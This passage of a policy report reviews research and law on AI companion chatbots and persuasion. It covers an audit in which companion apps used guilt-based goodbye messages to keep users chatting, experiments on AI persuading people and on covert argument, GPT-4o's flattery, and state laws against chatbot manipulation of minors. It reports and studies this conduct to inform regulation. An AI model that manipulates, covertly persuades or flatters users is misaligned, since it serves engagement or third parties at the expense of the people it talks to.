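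Other research is mixed. *CoMPASS* (2026), a test of whether chatbots encourage one-sided attachment, lists several studies that link companion use to loneliness, and two in which chatbots reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did. Both sets of results could be right if chatbots comfort people in the short term but displace friends in the long term. *CoMPASS* also mentions users who grieved when a company replaced the model behind their companion.

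The evidence on design is clearer. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit in which five of six major companion apps used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye, such as appeals to guilt or the fear of missing out. These tactics kept people chatting longer. They work much like autoplay, acting when a user has decided to stop.

### How well chatbots persuade

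Persuasion experiments are larger than the trials of companion chatbots and have more consistent results. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared chatbots with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a chatbot or a person who tried to raise that rating, and rated it again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

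| Persuader | Change compared with the control group | Chatbot's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the subjects and researched them in advance, and could win up to £1,000. After coaching with the chatbot that had beaten them, they were still about 4 points behind. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a chatbot gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

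The chatbots' advantage came from volume. They wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted a chatbot to human speed and length, it only matched the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted well how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were true, and people were poor at spotting the false ones. This fits *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), in which 76,977 people talked to 19 models about 707 issues and conversations dense with information persuaded best.

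Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that messages customised to the individual persuade much better than a single generic one. A service that generates content may therefore persuade people mainly because it can answer every objection at length, and less because it knows its user.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

To test persuasion in ordinary chatbot use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and recruited American voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject was relevant. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end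 one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their views.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in opinion | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Change in support for payments of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point, could be chance | 21 percentage points |
| Typical amount of text naming the policy | 54 words in each conversation that raised it | 212 words |

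The covert arguments were rare. The chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. This explains only part of the result, because the researchers estimated that the effect was still only 0.068 SD on people who did receive an argument. Users in the group were slightly more likely than the control group to think the service was trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it, although they did not use it measurably less during the trial.

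If every eight weeks added another 0.034 SD, the change would reach 0.22 SD within a year. Two findings make this unlikely. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings for covert arguments received 2.4 times as many as those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect also looked larger among people who had an opening in the day before the final survey than among those who had one in the previous week, as it would if the effect of each mention wore off. Velez and colleagues warn against reading this second comparison as causal, because the groups differed in how they used the service.

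The effects of open persuasion also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after 5 to 10 months, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. If the 21-point change faded in the same proportion as the chatbots' effect, about 3 points would remain. That could still decide a close vote, but a large lasting change would take many conversations, and neither study tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. Velez and colleagues would also have missed a very slow effect. An effect that grew by 0.05 SD a year, as in the earlier example of slow harm, would reach less than 0.01 SD in eight weeks, and their trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.05 SD or more.

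Both studies measured opinions, and one also measured donations, but neither measured mental health. The obstacle that limited covert persuasion may not apply to mental health. Only about 0.5% of American conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude in late September 2026 were about elections, so a chatbot has few natural chances to argue about politics, but it can flatter someone in any reply. People who confide in a companion chatbot bring up their feelings themselves. Likewise, people who ask which shoes to buy are inviting a recommendation.

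### Laws on companion chatbots

American states have moved faster on chatbots than they did on feeds. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in 2026. By September, 12 states had passed laws on companion chatbots, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Those in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All 12 require companies to tell users they are talking to an AI system, detect talk of suicide or self-harm, and refer those users to help. Ten add protections for minors, typically against sexual content, emotional manipulation and rewards for heavy use. Connecticut's law also bars companies from offering minors a chatbot that they could foresee is capable of certain harmful interactions.

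California's first law, from 2025, also requires chatbots to remind minors to take a break (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). On 10 September 2026 the state added Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT (Lecher, 2026). OpenAI supported the law. New York followed on 28 October with a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main terms for under-18s come from the texts published by CalMatters (2026) and the New York State Senate (2026).

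| Subject | California, mostly from July 2027 | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One hour a session and two hours a day, unless a parent changes the limit | No limit |
| Memory | Off unless a parent turns it on | No use of personal matters learned in an earlier session or over 12 hours ago |
| Flattery | Reasonable measures against excessive praise | Banned |
| Relationships | Reasonable measures against romantic interest and encouraging emotional reliance | No claim to a relationship, personal opinions or emotions |
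| Prolonging use | No notifications by default; reasonable measures against discouraging breaks | No pursuit of engagement that overrides safeguards |
| Advertising | No targeting based on personal information from conversations, though advertisements may match interests expressed in the current session | Not covered |
| Before release | Written assessment of risks to children | Not required |
| Enforcement | Public prosecutors and families can sue | The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation |

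California regulates the conditions of use, as the Meta settlement does, and adds independent audits. New York's law, which regulates what the chatbot writes, is stricter but vaguer, since almost any friendly reply might count as flattery. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State, a lobby group, objected that an earlier version of the bill would cover tutoring, accessibility and coding tools. The final law exempts customer service and technical tools only if they cannot discuss anything else, so a homework assistant that also chats would still be covered.

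New York's rules also affect adults, because a company must check a user's age before offering the banned features. A ban on expressing opinions may face the same free-speech challenges as the laws on feeds.

### Options for personalised persuasion services

Most of these laws reserve their strictest rules for minors and mainly target visible behaviour in a conversation. Other measures could apply to any service that persuades people individually, including feeds and sponsored agents.

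| Option | Tobacco counterpart | Evidence | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of aims | Court-ordered statements in which American cigarette makers admitted designing cigarettes to sustain addiction | Labelling messages as AI-written has not made them less persuasive, but people who think a chatbot is biased are harder to persuade | Users may stop reading the notices |
| Limits on optimising for time | Proposed cap on nicotine | Manipulative goodbyes prolong use; trials have not tested a limit on chatbots | Some long conversations are valuable, and companies can reward a substitute |
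| Duty to act in the user's interest | None in law; in 1954 cigarette makers publicly promised to put health first, and did not | The GPT-4o update pleased users without serving them | Courts would have to decide what is good for each user |
| Testing long-term effects before release | American rule that new tobacco products need the regulator's permission | Researchers have followed people for up to ten months after a conversation | Models would be out of date before the test ended |
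| Access for researchers | Public archive of industry documents | Covert persuasion has to appear in the replies, where outsiders can look for it | Conversations are very private |
| Liability | State lawsuits that led to the 1998 settlement | Meta accepted limits on teenagers' use after states sued | Companies may avoid sensitive subjects on which they now help people |

Disclosure costs companies little, so on Hill's reasoning it needs the least evidence. The current laws require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine, but users also need to know who is paying and what the company rewards in training. A notice that the company earns money if the user buys something would be more useful than one saying that the assistant is an AI.

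Limits on optimising chatbots for time spent have the same weakness that regulators found with feeds, which is that companies can optimise for something else. A company barred from rewarding long conversations could reward users' approval instead, which is how GPT-4o came to flatter people. California's two-hour daily limit avoids this problem for children, but it applies to each company separately, so a child could use three companies' chatbots for six hours a day.

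A duty to act in the user's interest would cover these substitutes, because the law would not have to name the signal. Doctors and lawyers already have such a duty, and a company that writes advice resembles them more than a company that sorts other people's posts does. But the duty is hard to define. An earlier draft of Adam's Law included a general duty to ensure that chatbots posed no unreasonable risk to minors, and the legislature replaced it with specific requirements. Courts could more easily apply a narrower duty never to put an advertiser's interest ahead of the user's.

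Finding enough people for the one-year trial described earlier would be easy, since it would need only about one in 96,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The main obstacle is time, because a year is a long delay for a company that replaces its models every few months. The company could instead release the model and run the randomised comparison suggested for feeds, giving one group a version that remembers less and was not rewarded in training for users' approval. California's assessment before release covers foreseeable harms but does not require a company to measure slow ones.

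Velez and colleagues propose that auditors regularly send chatbots the same questions and watch for a change in slant. This would detect a hidden instruction given to every user. It would miss what a chatbot writes to someone after a year of conversation, so researchers would also need conversations that volunteers agree to share. Company logs with names removed would be better still, but people's confessions can still identify them.

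Liability may work better for chatbots than for feeds. In K.G.M.'s case, nobody could say how much of the harm came from strangers' posts and how much from design. A chatbot's words come from the company's own product, so Section 230 fits them poorly, and a record of the conversation may exist. Adam's Law requires companies that know of a child's serious self-harm to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. ABC News reported that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Lawsuits still work best for sudden, documented disasters. A user who has slowly lost touch with friends over five years would have thousands of harmless-looking conversations and little evidence to show a jury.
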